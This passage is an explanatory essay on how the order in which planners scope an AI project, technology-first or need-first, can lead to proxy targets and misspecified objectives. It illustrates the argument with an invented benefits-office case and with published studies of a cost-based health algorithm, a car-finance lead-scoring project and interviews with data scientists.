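# Technology-First and Need-First Scoping as a Source of Proxy Goals in Deployed AI

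## What technology-first and need-first mean, and what a proxy goal is

Scoping is the stage of an AI project when planners decide what to build and what it is for. In technology-first scoping, planners choose a method, product or dataset before they state the problem. In need-first scoping, they first state whose problem they want to solve and what would count as solving it, then choose a method. The order may affect how the finished system behaves, because builders can only train a model toward something they can measure. A proxy goal is a measurable stand-in that a system pursues in place of what people wanted. Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the goal builders gave a system and the goal they meant it to serve.

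### From an aim to an action

Suppose a benefits office pays housing support to 100,000 households and wants to make fewer wrong payments. The office takes five steps before its plan affects any household: it settles on a need, turns the need into a construct, picks a target variable, sets a score threshold and decides on an action. At each step, something easier to handle can replace the original aim.

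The need is for fewer wrong payments, whether too large or too small. An overpayment loses public money and may later leave the household in debt, while an underpayment leaves the household short. Official statistics count both. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates overpayments and underpayments in a British system that serves about 24.3 million people. American federal agencies estimated about $186 billion of improper payments for fiscal year 2025, according to *Payment Integrity* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most of that was overpayment, but Government Executive (2026) reported that at least $10 billion was money the government should have sent and did not. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by Britain's public spending auditor, excluded underpayments,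 which can be a reasonable limit for an audit. But if the imaginary office sets the same limit for a new system, it narrows the goal to "fewer overpayments" before anyone starts work on a model, and the project will not address the problem of a household that gets £40 a month too little.

A construct is the thing one wants to know but cannot observe directly. Here it is whether a household's payment differs from what the rules allow, which depends on facts the office may not hold, such as who lives at the address and what they earned. Fraud is a different construct, though a tempting one to use instead. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP report on accounts 2024-25* (2025), the British department counts an overpayment as fraud when it considers that the claimant should reasonably have known they were not entitled to the money. This definition relies on a judgment about the claimant's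 state of mind and leaves out every payment that staff got wrong. Dunton (2026), in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, reported that members of Parliament complained in February 2026 that the department's plans did not focus enough on staff mistakes.

The target variable is the recorded quantity that engineers train a model to predict. The office has 20,000 files from past reviews, and in each one a reviewer ticked either "overpayment found" or "no overpayment found." That tick becomes the target variable. But the reviewers never looked for underpayments, and they saw only the claims that somebody had picked out for review. Some of the ticks may also record missing paperwork on a correct payment. GAO notes that, in the American estimates, agencies treat a payment as improper when they lack the documents to tell whether it was proper.

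Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe problem formulation as the work of turning an amorphous goal into one that a team can address by predicting the value of a variable. This also happens outside welfare. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank wants to know an applicant's creditworthiness and predicts the chance of a missed payment. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer that may measure the quality of its employees by their past salaries. A system can also use a stand-in without a trained model. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a case that Human Rights Watch found in Britain's Universal Credit benefit. The system added up wages over a rolling month, so a worker who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April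 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month.

The trained model gives each claim a score, here between 0 and 1, and somebody must choose a threshold above which the office acts. If there are staff for 2,000 reviews a month, the office may simply set the threshold so that 2,000 claims score above it. Or it may weigh costs. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the claims with score *p* are overpaid, that a review costs £60, and that finding an overpayment recovers £400 on average. A review pays for itself when 400*p* > 60, so the threshold is 0.15. Now suppose that the office stops payments during a review, and that stopping a correct payment does the household £200 worth of harm. The condition becomes 400*p* > 60 + 200(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to about 0.43. The model is the same in both calculations, and the first threshold is lower only because it leaves out the harm to households.

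Last, the office acts on the score by telephoning the household, asking for a payslip, opening an investigation or suspending the payment. A score that justifies a telephone call may not justify a suspension. Even at a threshold of 0.43, more than half of the claims with exactly that score are not overpaid. A caseworker who treats a high score as proof of overpayment has replaced "this payment is wrong" with "this claim resembles claims that reviewers once marked." Managers can add another substitution by treating the number of pounds recovered as a measure of accuracy.

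Using a proxy can be reasonable. Income is a workable proxy for socioeconomic status at the top and bottom of the scale, as Jacobs and Wallach point out, but a poor one for an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. They use the social science term "construct validity" for how well a measured variable captures the construct behind it, and they insist that it is always a matter of degree. Finding a proxy goal in a deployed system therefore proves little unless we also know how far the goal departs from the aim and who is harmed as a result.

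### What the planners fix first

Design researchers make a similar distinction. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026), a study of AI design with industry practitioners, describes technology-centered innovation as starting from what a model can do or what data are available, and user-centered innovation as starting from people's needs, preferences and behavior. A technology-centered team can be sure its product is feasible but may find little room for ideas that suit users. A user-centered team may propose something that nobody can build or that does not need AI.

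In the benefits office, a technology-first project might start when a vendor offers a fraud-scoring product, or when the data team notices that 20,000 closed reviews would make a training set. The office then looks for a problem the tool could help with. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an early AI concept for a system that approves or denies benefit applications by inferring the likelihood of fraud from credit reports and social media activity. As described, the concept includes a method and a source of data, but no account of what is wrong with the decisions people make now.

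A need-first project would start by finding out why payments go wrong. Staff might learn that most errors occur when households report a change in wages late, and that a reminder would prevent many of them. The British government guide *Learning about users and their needs* says a team should write down that people need a reminder, without yet specifying an email or a letter. The government's *Service Standard* also warns that the real problem may not be the one the team first thought of.

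The office could also start from a sum of money that the institution wants to save or recover, which is savings-first scoping. The British government has committed to saving £14.6 billion by 2030-31 through case reviews and new legislation, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Such a commitment makes savings-first scoping a serious rival explanation, because an office that must recover a fixed sum will care about overpayments whatever technology it owns, if any. It does not show how anyone scoped a particular system.

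Real projects mix these starting points. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the building of a text classifier for Brazil's national participation platform. Citizens had filed over 60,000 proposals, more than agencies could read by hand, so there was a need. But the AI work was not in the agreed work plan; the delivery team proposed it and the government side endorsed it. General-purpose models, such as large language models, make a technology-first start even easier because developers train them for no single use and adapt them afterward. *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* (Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman, 2025) observes that an innovator can now try out an existing model instead of collecting data and building one.

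When the two starting points of a mixed project conflict, it helps to look at which one the project kept. Suppose the office discovers that its files record no underpayments. If it pays for new checks to find them, the need came first. If it
 narrows its aim to fit the files, the dataset came first. But the office may also narrow its aim because correcting underpayments saves no money, and an outsider who saw only the finished system could not tell which of these reasons was behind the change.

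### Labels and test scores

The office's model is a supervised model, which engineers train on past examples with the answers, called labels, attached. Here the label is the reviewer's tick. Each file also contains features, such as rent, household size and recent changes of job. The engineers use 16,000 of the 20,000 files for training and hold back 4,000. During training, a program repeatedly predicts a file's label from its features, compares the prediction with the actual label, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. The engineers then run the finished model on the 4,000 held-back files and count how often its predictions match the labels. This test guards against a model that has merely memorized its training examples.

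Testing on separate households doesn't protect against a bad label, because the same reviewers labeled both the training and test households by ticking the same box. Suppose 300 of the 4,000 test households were receiving too little, and the reviewers ticked "no overpayment found" for all of them. A model that didn't flag those households would be scored correct on all 300. A model that flagged them would serve the office's aim better, but its accuracy would be 7.5 percentage points lower. A perfect test score would mean only that the model reproduces the reviewers' ticks, including where they miss underpayments.

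Jacobs and Wallach separate this kind of test from predictive validity, which is whether a measure agrees with related facts that did not go into it. Their example is a type of model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, which uses the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it. Of two equally sick patients, the one with worse access to doctors will usually have lower costs. Comparing the predictions with the patients' health can expose this problem, which a comparison with cost records would miss. Saxena and colleagues make a related distinction between "making the thing right" and "making the right thing," and they define a model's performance by whether it carries out a task that fulfills a human need.

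An outside check for the benefits office would mean drawing claims at random and having staff examine each one for errors in both directions. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes a similar annual sampling exercise, which measures fraud and error in five or six benefits directly and reports the results in four categories, three of overpayment and one of underpayment. But sampling takes money and staff time, and a team that already has 20,000 labels may not see why it should pay for more.

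### Whose need counts

Need-first scoping depends on a prior decision about whose need to meet. The Government Digital Service's *User needs and revolutions* (2014) quotes a 2010 letter in which Martha Lane Fox, then the UK's Digital Champion, urged the government to put citizens' needs ahead of departments' needs. The official guidance in *Learning about users and their needs* defines user needs as those a service must satisfy for the user to get the right outcome, and includes caseworkers, inspectors and others who provide the service among the people teams should consider.

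That picture fits enforcement work less well. Government Executive's *Compliers, Not Customers* (2000) argues that a tax agency or a police department works mainly for the community at large, and that the people it deals with every day are not its primary customers. In *Co-Production, Interdependence and Publicness*, Alford (2015) distinguishes beneficiaries, such as welfare recipients, who receive a service without paying for it directly, from "obligatees," such as prisoners and regulated firms, on whom the state imposes something they do not want. Alford treats these as roles that one person can hold at once, and a claimant under review holds both.

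The imaginary office faces several needs. Claimants need the right amount on time and no unexplained suspensions. Caseworkers need a queue of cases worth opening, with reasons they can check. The agency needs lower losses and clean accounts. (The National Audit Office noted in 2025 that auditors had qualified their opinion on the British department's accounts for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error.) Taxpayers' interest is wider than the agency's savings, because they want the money to go where the legislature intended, including to households that get less than they are entitled to.

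Even a single claimant's need has more than one measure. Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, distinguished normative need, which an expert defines against a standard; felt need, which is what people say they want when asked; expressed need, which is felt need turned into a demand; and comparative need, which exists when people lack a service that others with the same characteristics receive. A household that does not know it is underpaid has a normative need and probably a comparative one, but it feels no need and files no complaint. If the office studies its complaints log to learn what claimants need, it will miss that household. A need-first project can therefore also start from a proxy. Bradshaw also stressed that calling someone "in need" is a value judgment, and better data will not settle a dispute over values.

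### Purpose, and the question of cause

Requirements engineering is the discipline of finding out, recording and checking what a system must do and for whom. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's survey of the field, *Requirements Engineering*, holds that the primary measure of a software system's success is how well it meets its purpose, and counts finding out what problem needs solving among the most important early goals. It also warns that people with a stake in a system may want conflicting things. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a machine learning model as a "learned specification derived from data," so whoever picks the labels writes part of the specification, perhaps without noticing. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) urges practitioners to make the choice of prediction task an explicit step, with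 documented alternatives and the stakeholders' agreement.

It is hard to tell whether the order of scoping itself causes objective misspecification, because different starting points can lead to the same proxy. In the benefits office, a technology-first team could end up predicting the tick box because the box was already there, a savings-first team would choose it to save money, and a need-first team might accept it because there was no other record. There are theoretical reasons to expect the starting point to make a difference, but isolating its effect would require comparing projects that had similar data and financial pressure but started differently. It is also hard to estimate how often the starting point causes misspecification, because courts and inquiries mostly examine systems that have already gone wrong, and a count of those omits the technology-first projects that turned out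 well.

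## Why starting from the technology could produce the wrong objective

Technology-first scoping could lead a team to the wrong objective because it rules out options early. Once a team has committed to its data and method, it can pursue only objectives that the data capture and the method can use, and changing the objective later takes time and money. This argument has four steps, and a team can avoid the wrong objective at any of them.

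### From a fixed dataset to a wrong target

Suppose the managers of the imaginary benefits office have already decided to train a supervised model on their 20,000 closed review files. That commits the office to ranking households and acting on the ones at the top. A reminder to everyone whose wages change might prevent more errors, but it needs no ranking, so nobody on a modeling project has much reason to propose it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the same narrowing of options in American criminal justice, where officials predict who will miss a court date to decide whom to detain, and neglect ways of helping people turn up.

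The engineers then list what they could predict. The files record whether a reviewer ticked "overpayment found" and, say, whether the household missed a deadline for sending in documents. The engineers list those two columns as candidates and leave out underpayment because nobody recorded it.

The engineers train a model on each candidate target and find that missed deadlines are much easier to predict, since households that miss one deadline have often missed others. Predictability is a legitimate reason to prefer a target, because a model that cannot predict its target is useless. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 15 data scientists, who weighed predictability alongside validity and sometimes replaced a target that was too hard to predict. But predictability has an advantage over validity here, because the engineers can measure it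 within minutes, while nobody can tell from the files how closely a missed deadline tracks a wrong payment.

Finally, the engineers test each model against its own target. The model that predicts missed deadlines scores higher, partly because its task was easier, and the office deploys a system that identifies people who file paperwork late.

The office could have paid for new records, chosen the target for other reasons, or tested both models on a random sample of properly checked claims. Cost and temptation can lead a technology-first team to the wrong objective, but they don't make that outcome inevitable. A need-first team might face the same two columns, but it would not yet have promised anyone a model.

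### Earlier versions of the argument

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan described part of this problem in 1964 as the "law of the instrument," which holds that a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. The psychologist Abraham Maslow published a similar remark two years later. Kaplan also warned of "the drunkard's search," in which a man looks for his key under the street lamp because the light is better there. A team that has already chosen its method risks the boy's mistake, and one that has already chosen its dataset risks the drunkard's.

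In 2019 Andrew Selbst and four colleagues applied the idea to machine learning and called it the "solutionism trap." They argued that developers who start with the technology and work outward never get a chance to ask whether to build the system at all. They thought the danger was greatest where people still disagree about what outcome would be fair, or where the system depends on things nobody can measure.

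*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported AI failures from 2012 to 2021 and argues that both critics and sellers of AI tend to assume that deployed systems work. One of its categories is the "practically impossible" task, where no accessible data measure the goal, so developers fall back on an inappropriate proxy. The paper puts many predictive policing tools in this category because they need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and police have only records of what people reported and what officers looked for. Because the cases come from a database of incidents and controversies, they can illustrate how AI fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

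Wang and colleagues make a broader criticism of predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and basing a decision on the prediction. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) likewise observe that designers build many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight that were especially consequential. They found at least partial evidence for each of their seven objections in all eight, and they would require developers to justify such a system before using it. One objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A school may correctly predict that a student will leave, but extra tutoring will not help if the student is leaving because the family is moving to another city.

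This criticism applies to the method, so a need-first team that chose the same kind of prediction would face the same objections. The order of scoping matters only if a need-first team is more likely to notice those objections in time.

### A simple model of the trade-off

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how choosing the most predictable target can backfire. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's score and its target, and let *v* be the correlation between the target and the need. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one. We can estimate *r* from an ordinary test set, but not *v*, which is one simple measure of construct validity.

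Suppose the score *S*, the target *T* and the need *N* each have mean 0 and variance 1 and are linearly related. Then *N* = *vT* + *u*, where *u* is the part of the need that the target misses. Suppose also that the score relates to the need only through the target, so that *S* is uncorrelated with *u*. Since the correlation of *S* with *T* is *r*, the correlation of *S* with *N* is *r* × *v*.

Suppose target A is the missed deadline, with *r* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.3, and target B is the reviewer's tick, with *r* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.7. The score trained on A has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 with the need, and the score trained on B has 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Yet A has the higher test-set result, 0.9 against 0.6. Improving the model for A would not close the gap, because even a perfect prediction of A would have a correlation of only 0.3 with the need. The *r* for B could drop to about 0.39 before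 its correlation with the need fell to A's 0.27.

In these terms, need-first scoping adds a minimum value of *v* and the option not to build. If the office requires a *v* of at least 0.5, A is excluded however well the model predicts it. If A is the only target in the files, the office has to collect better records, try the reminder, or leave things as they are. A minimum is a blunt rule that could exclude a target with a *v* of 0.45 and an *r* of 0.95, which would slightly outperform B. It is justified because, under the model's assumptions, a target's *v* limits how useful any score trained on it can be.

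Estimating *v* requires measuring the need directly for at least a few households. If staff fully checked 200 randomly chosen claims, the standard errors on the two correlations would be roughly 0.06 and 0.04, small enough to tell 0.3 from 0.7. The office would need a larger sample if wrong payments were rare. Even so, checking a few hundred claims costs little compared with building and running a fraud model, though it is useful only if the office can still act on the result.

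### A health-care model that predicted cost

The best-known real example is the cost-based health-care model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial version that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex conditions extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

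The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical spending the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial model works. This team had the model's inputs, scores and label, as well as health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, first on cost and then on illness.

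The model predicted cost well for both groups: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed Black patients to be sicker. The gap arose because the model was trained to predict cost, and among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year. The authors suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured patients, and that distrust and doctors' biases may reduce its use further.

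The researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. Two-thirds of the data was used for training and the rest for testing. For the patients each model ranked in the top 3%, the table gives the share of each outcome they accounted for and the proportion who were Black.

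| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Real data illustrate the last step of the causal argument. Each model predicted its own training label best, so a team that compared them on cost would keep the cost model. It would then select patients who account for 10.5% of chronic conditions, when another model could have found patients who account for 14.8%.

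The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' discretion at the hospital had reduced the disparity much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

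The experiment isolates the effect of the label but not of the order of scoping, because it did not cover how the developers arrived at cost. Starting from the technology could have led them there, since cost was already in the insurance claims and was the industry's usual target. A Society of Actuaries evaluation judged ten widely used models by how well they predicted it. But the care program was partly meant to save money, so starting from savings could have led to the same label. The records also allowed other labels, since the manufacturer was able to count chronic conditions in its own data, so the problem was the choice among the available targets.

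### When a better model makes a bad label worse

Researchers use the term label bias for model errors caused by a difference between the recorded label and the outcome people care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses a wider term, "target variable bias," and also discusses "omitted payoffs bias," in which the label leaves out some of what decision-makers value.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that raising *r* for a given target can do harm, although in the simple model above it always helps, if only a little. Its main example is a model that predicts arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives where police patrol heavily, that person probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer offenses to build up the same record there. If neighborhood itself has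 little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in the future, but more likely to be arrested. Adding neighborhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime.

Their rule, for models in which a feature enters linearly, is to leave the feature out if, among people alike on the other features, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Checking this requires data on the true outcome. For their analysis of 25,918 felony cases from an American county, they had to simulate the offending, so the case for leaving out location depended on what they assumed about neighborhoods and crime.

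However, they also proved that extra information generally helps if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise. In that situation, the *r* × *v* formula underestimates how well a score tracks the need, because the score can track the need better than it tracks the noisy label. But random noise could not produce a target like A. No feature can predict noise, so with a purely noisy label *r* could never exceed *v*. When a model predicts a target far better than the target tracks the need, the features must be capturing a systematic difference between the two, which in the hospital data was access to care.

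A health label can have the same defect as a cost label. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model underestimated risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when compared with a label that also counts blood tests given to the whole population. A count of chronic conditions drawn from medical records was a better label than cost for the care program, but it was still a proxy and may likewise miss illness that no doctor has diagnosed.

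Attempts to make a model fair can also go wrong if the team checks fairness against the proxy. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) used synthetic data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train a model to predict spending. Black and white patients with the same score had different costs. Adding race as a feature closed that gap at the threshold for referral to a doctor, but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The paper's method can expose a biased proxy only if the team has at least one unbiased proxy to compare it with, and a team confined to its original dataset may not have one.

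### Rival explanations

One objection is that finding a proxy in a technology-first project proves nothing, because every measurable target is a proxy. Wang and colleagues accept that some mismatch between target and construct will nearly always remain. Dropping the model would not remove it, since an office would still rely on an income threshold or a caseworker's impression. Need-first scoping can therefore at best narrow the gap. The hospital experiment suggests that the size of the gap matters, because different labels from the same patients led to very different selections. Wang and colleagues point out that the gap also matters more in these systems than in much social science, because officials apply the proxy to individuals, so the errors cannot average out over a group.

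Financial motives are another possible source of the wrong objective, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues give the example of a police force that wants to issue as many speeding tickets as possible while the public wants safer roads. A model that predicts tickets would serve the force's goal well. Similarly, a benefits office that puts savings first could measure *v* against pounds recovered and be satisfied with a high value. Its measurement would be sound, but its chosen goal leaves out underpaid households.

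The two explanations predict different responses when someone offers a better target at little extra cost. An office that used the overpayment tick only because it was in the files should welcome a label that also captures underpayments, while an office that needs to recover a fixed sum has a reason to refuse it. The health-care manufacturer worked on a new label when researchers brought it evidence. This suggests that it had not simply wanted to predict cost, although cost remained part of the new index.

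An institution can also cause the damage by disregarding the law. If the law requires evidence of a debt before an agency collects it, an agency that collects without evidence acts unlawfully, even if its target fits the need well. That possibility matters for the automated benefit decisions that courts and official inquiries have examined. Sometimes the stated purpose is not the real one. Raji and colleagues note that public agencies may adopt AI as a symbol of progress or as a smokescreen for an unpopular policy. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) urges designers and critics to attend to the political conditions that shape a design. Stating the need carefully will not restrain an institution that knows the need and has decided to ignore it.

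The last objection is that starting from a new capability can reveal a need that nobody had voiced. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists who tinkered with the data at hand sometimes reached solutions that would have been hard to anticipate through top-down planning. In the benefits office, an analyst exploring the files might find a way to identify households that qualify for support but have never claimed it. A study of user needs could easily overlook these households.

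This objection seems right, and the causal argument must account for it. Where an idea came from probably matters less than what the team can still change afterward. If the analyst's team states whose problem it now hopes to solve, checks the target against a sample of real households and remains free to stop, it has recovered most of what need-first scoping offers. The risk is greatest when an early choice of data or method also commits the team to keeping it.

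### Three questions to ask of a case

Three questions help separate these explanations in a given case: what did the planners fix first, did the target differ from the need, and would need-first scoping have changed the target?

Evidence about what came first must come from the beginning of the project. Contracts, budget papers, early proposals and testimony from people who were present can show whether a dataset, product or savings figure was in place before anyone described the problem. A statement of purpose written after deployment is weak evidence, because nearly every system has one by then.

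To judge whether the target differed from the need, an investigator must compare it with something other than the training label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did using measures of illness. The investigator must also specify whose need the system was meant to meet.

It is hardest to establish whether need-first scoping would have changed the target, because that project never took place. A change is more likely if a better target was available at the time, if someone could have found the gap with a check the project had the resources to run, and if the people who found it had the authority to change course. It is less likely if every available target was equally poor and the institution had to act, or if the institution would have put a savings target ahead of the finding.

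The published account of the health-care model leaves the order of events unclear but shows that the target departed from patients' needs. Need-first scoping could well have changed the label, since the manufacturer's own data could have exposed the gap, and it might have done so even if the sponsors had cared only about money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care-management programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A team that first asked how the program would save money would have had good reason to predict avoidable costs. In the hospital experiment, using that label raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

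## How developers choose what a model predicts: field studies, interviews and published designs

The researchers who examined the health-care model could establish that it predicted cost, but not why its developers had chosen that target. Learning how a team chooses a target variable requires watching the team at work, interviewing its members afterward, or comparing what they built with what they said they wanted. Researchers have done all three, in car finance, education and medicine. The teams they describe in most detail had an aim before they had a target, so these projects help show how far a stated aim protects a team from adopting a proxy goal.

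### A car-finance project and its chain of proxies

Passi and Barocas studied a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, where one of them worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017. The company's central data science team of eight to eleven people takes on projects for its subsidiaries. Over the six months, the researcher conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, analysts and executives and wrote over 400 pages of field notes.

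The project was for CarCorp, a pseudonym for a subsidiary that collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a low credit score (between 300 and 600) or a short credit history. Car dealers pay for these details, called leads, so that they can contact the people. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The manager already planned to use data science, so the method was partly settled. But the aim was a business one, and one of the company's analysts recalled that colleagues had long been talking about lead quality.

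They disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. Everyone accepted that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers approve loans differently, so one dealer might accept a person another would turn away. The task therefore became matching people with dealers by predicting which dealer was most likely to approve each person's loan.

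To match leads with dealers, the data scientists needed records of past approvals. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and they had little reason to start. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without this information and urged the business team to invest in collecting it. The two teams then discussed what they could predict with the data they already had.

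CarCorp had approximate credit score ranges for about 10% of the leads, which people had reported themselves or lending agencies had supplied. It relied on these ranges because American law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. Adding the ranges improved the company's predictions of who could get financing. The business team wondered whether machine learning could predict the range for the other 90%. A person with a high predicted score would then count as financeable.

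The scores still had to be simplified because suppliers grouped them into different ranges. One supplier might use a range of 476 to 525 and another a range of 451 to 500, so the data scientist could not use the ranges directly as labels. Business analysts suggested a cutoff of 500 because, according to market research and conventional wisdom in the trade, a score above that made approval much more likely. The data scientist could then ignore most of the differences between suppliers and sort people into two groups, above 500 and below.

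Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies." A score above 500 stood for a dealer's decision, which stood for financeability, which stood for lead quality. Lead quality mattered to CarCorp because it wanted to keep its dealers. Each replacement had a practical reason: "quality" was too vague to predict, the approval records were missing, and the score ranges did not line up. No one had to decide to give up the original aim. But the losses can add up, since each further link in the *r* × *v* model multiplies in another correlation below 1.

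The last link was also hard to predict. Many people fell between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the threshold, and these were the people the company most needed to tell apart. The data scientist's best models separated them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data on incomes by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not find out whether the data would help without paying for it first, and decided against it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

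The data scientist blamed the data. A business analyst blamed the problem itself, arguing that people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for a thousand, such as gambling, divorce or an unsteady income, many of which no dataset would capture. Passi and Barocas point out that the analyst was explaining why it is hard to tell whether a person's credit score is above or below 500, not why it is hard to find good leads for dealers. The analyst had come to judge the project by its latest proxy.

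The choice between the two versions would also have mattered to borrowers. The matching version would still let CarCorp send a person with a score of 480 to the dealer most likely to say yes, whereas the threshold version would drop that person even if dealers had financed similar people before. But Passi and Barocas note that matching people to dealers' past decisions would reproduce any bias in those decisions, while a threshold might bring dealers customers they would otherwise have overlooked. The staff did not explicitly debate these consequences. The project started from the needs of the dealers and CarCorp, and no version of its target covered what borrowers presumably needed most, a loan on affordable terms.

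This is a single project, which the researchers chose because it showed the work of formulating the problem especially clearly, though they say they observed similar dynamics in several others. It never produced a deployed system, because the company stopped when the model could not predict its target. Nobody seems to have asked whether the target was still a good stand-in for lead quality, and that question might never have come up if the model had separated the people around 500 well.

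### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight from education and seven from health care, for an hour each between September and December 2023. Participants first described a past project and how their team had picked its target. They then imagined building a model to find patients with high "medical acuity" or students who were "academically at-risk." The interviewer gave them a list of outcomes in an imaginary dataset and asked which would make better or worse targets, then showed them how well a model could predict each outcome and asked again. This exercise let the researchers observe some of the reasoning directly instead of relying entirely on participants' memories.

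The participants judged a possible target by five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, resource requirements and portability. Simplicity is how easy the target and model are to explain and maintain, and resource requirements are the time and money they take. Portability is whether the same definition will work in another school, clinic or region. These criteria often conflict. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool for schools across the United States had considered a model with several target variables. It might have been more valid, but he or she dropped it because the extra code was unreliable. Another participant settled for coarse information about animals' health because some veterinary clinics would not have had more detailed records.

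The participants applied some of the five criteria more strictly than others. Several had a fixed cutoff for predictive performance. One would continue with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants were more willing to compromise on validity, especially if it saved work or the stakes seemed low. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive performance is a single number, while judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. If so, developers will drop a project more or less automatically when its model scores poorly, but will drop one with a poor target only if someone checks the target.

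When a target fell short, the participants changed it in one of five ways, which Guerdan and colleagues call swapping, composing, piggybacking, bridging and refining. Swapping means replacing one outcome with another. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes found a cardiovascular outcome hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biological measurements in the data. The model's inputs overlapped so much with the definition of the new outcome that the overlap may partly explain the model's success. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic. By this definition, CarCorp's move from dealers' decisions to credit scores was also a swap.

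Composing means combining several outcomes into one target. One participant wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students. Grades reflect knowledge as well as effort, so the participant predicted each student's grades from standardized test scores and treated any shortfall as a sign of weak work ethic. A student whose test scores predicted a 3.4 average but who earned a 2.9 would get a −0.5. Students who did poorly on this measure were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions also correlated with who stayed in college and graduated. These results support the measure, but an illness or a night job could produce the same shortfall and also lead a student to drop out.

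A composed target can be hard to defend to colleagues. Another participant built a model that combined several outcomes to estimate students' engagement with a piece of software. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it showed that their new features had not improved engagement. The participant went back to single outcomes, which were seen as "hard data," but still thought the combined measure had been more valid.

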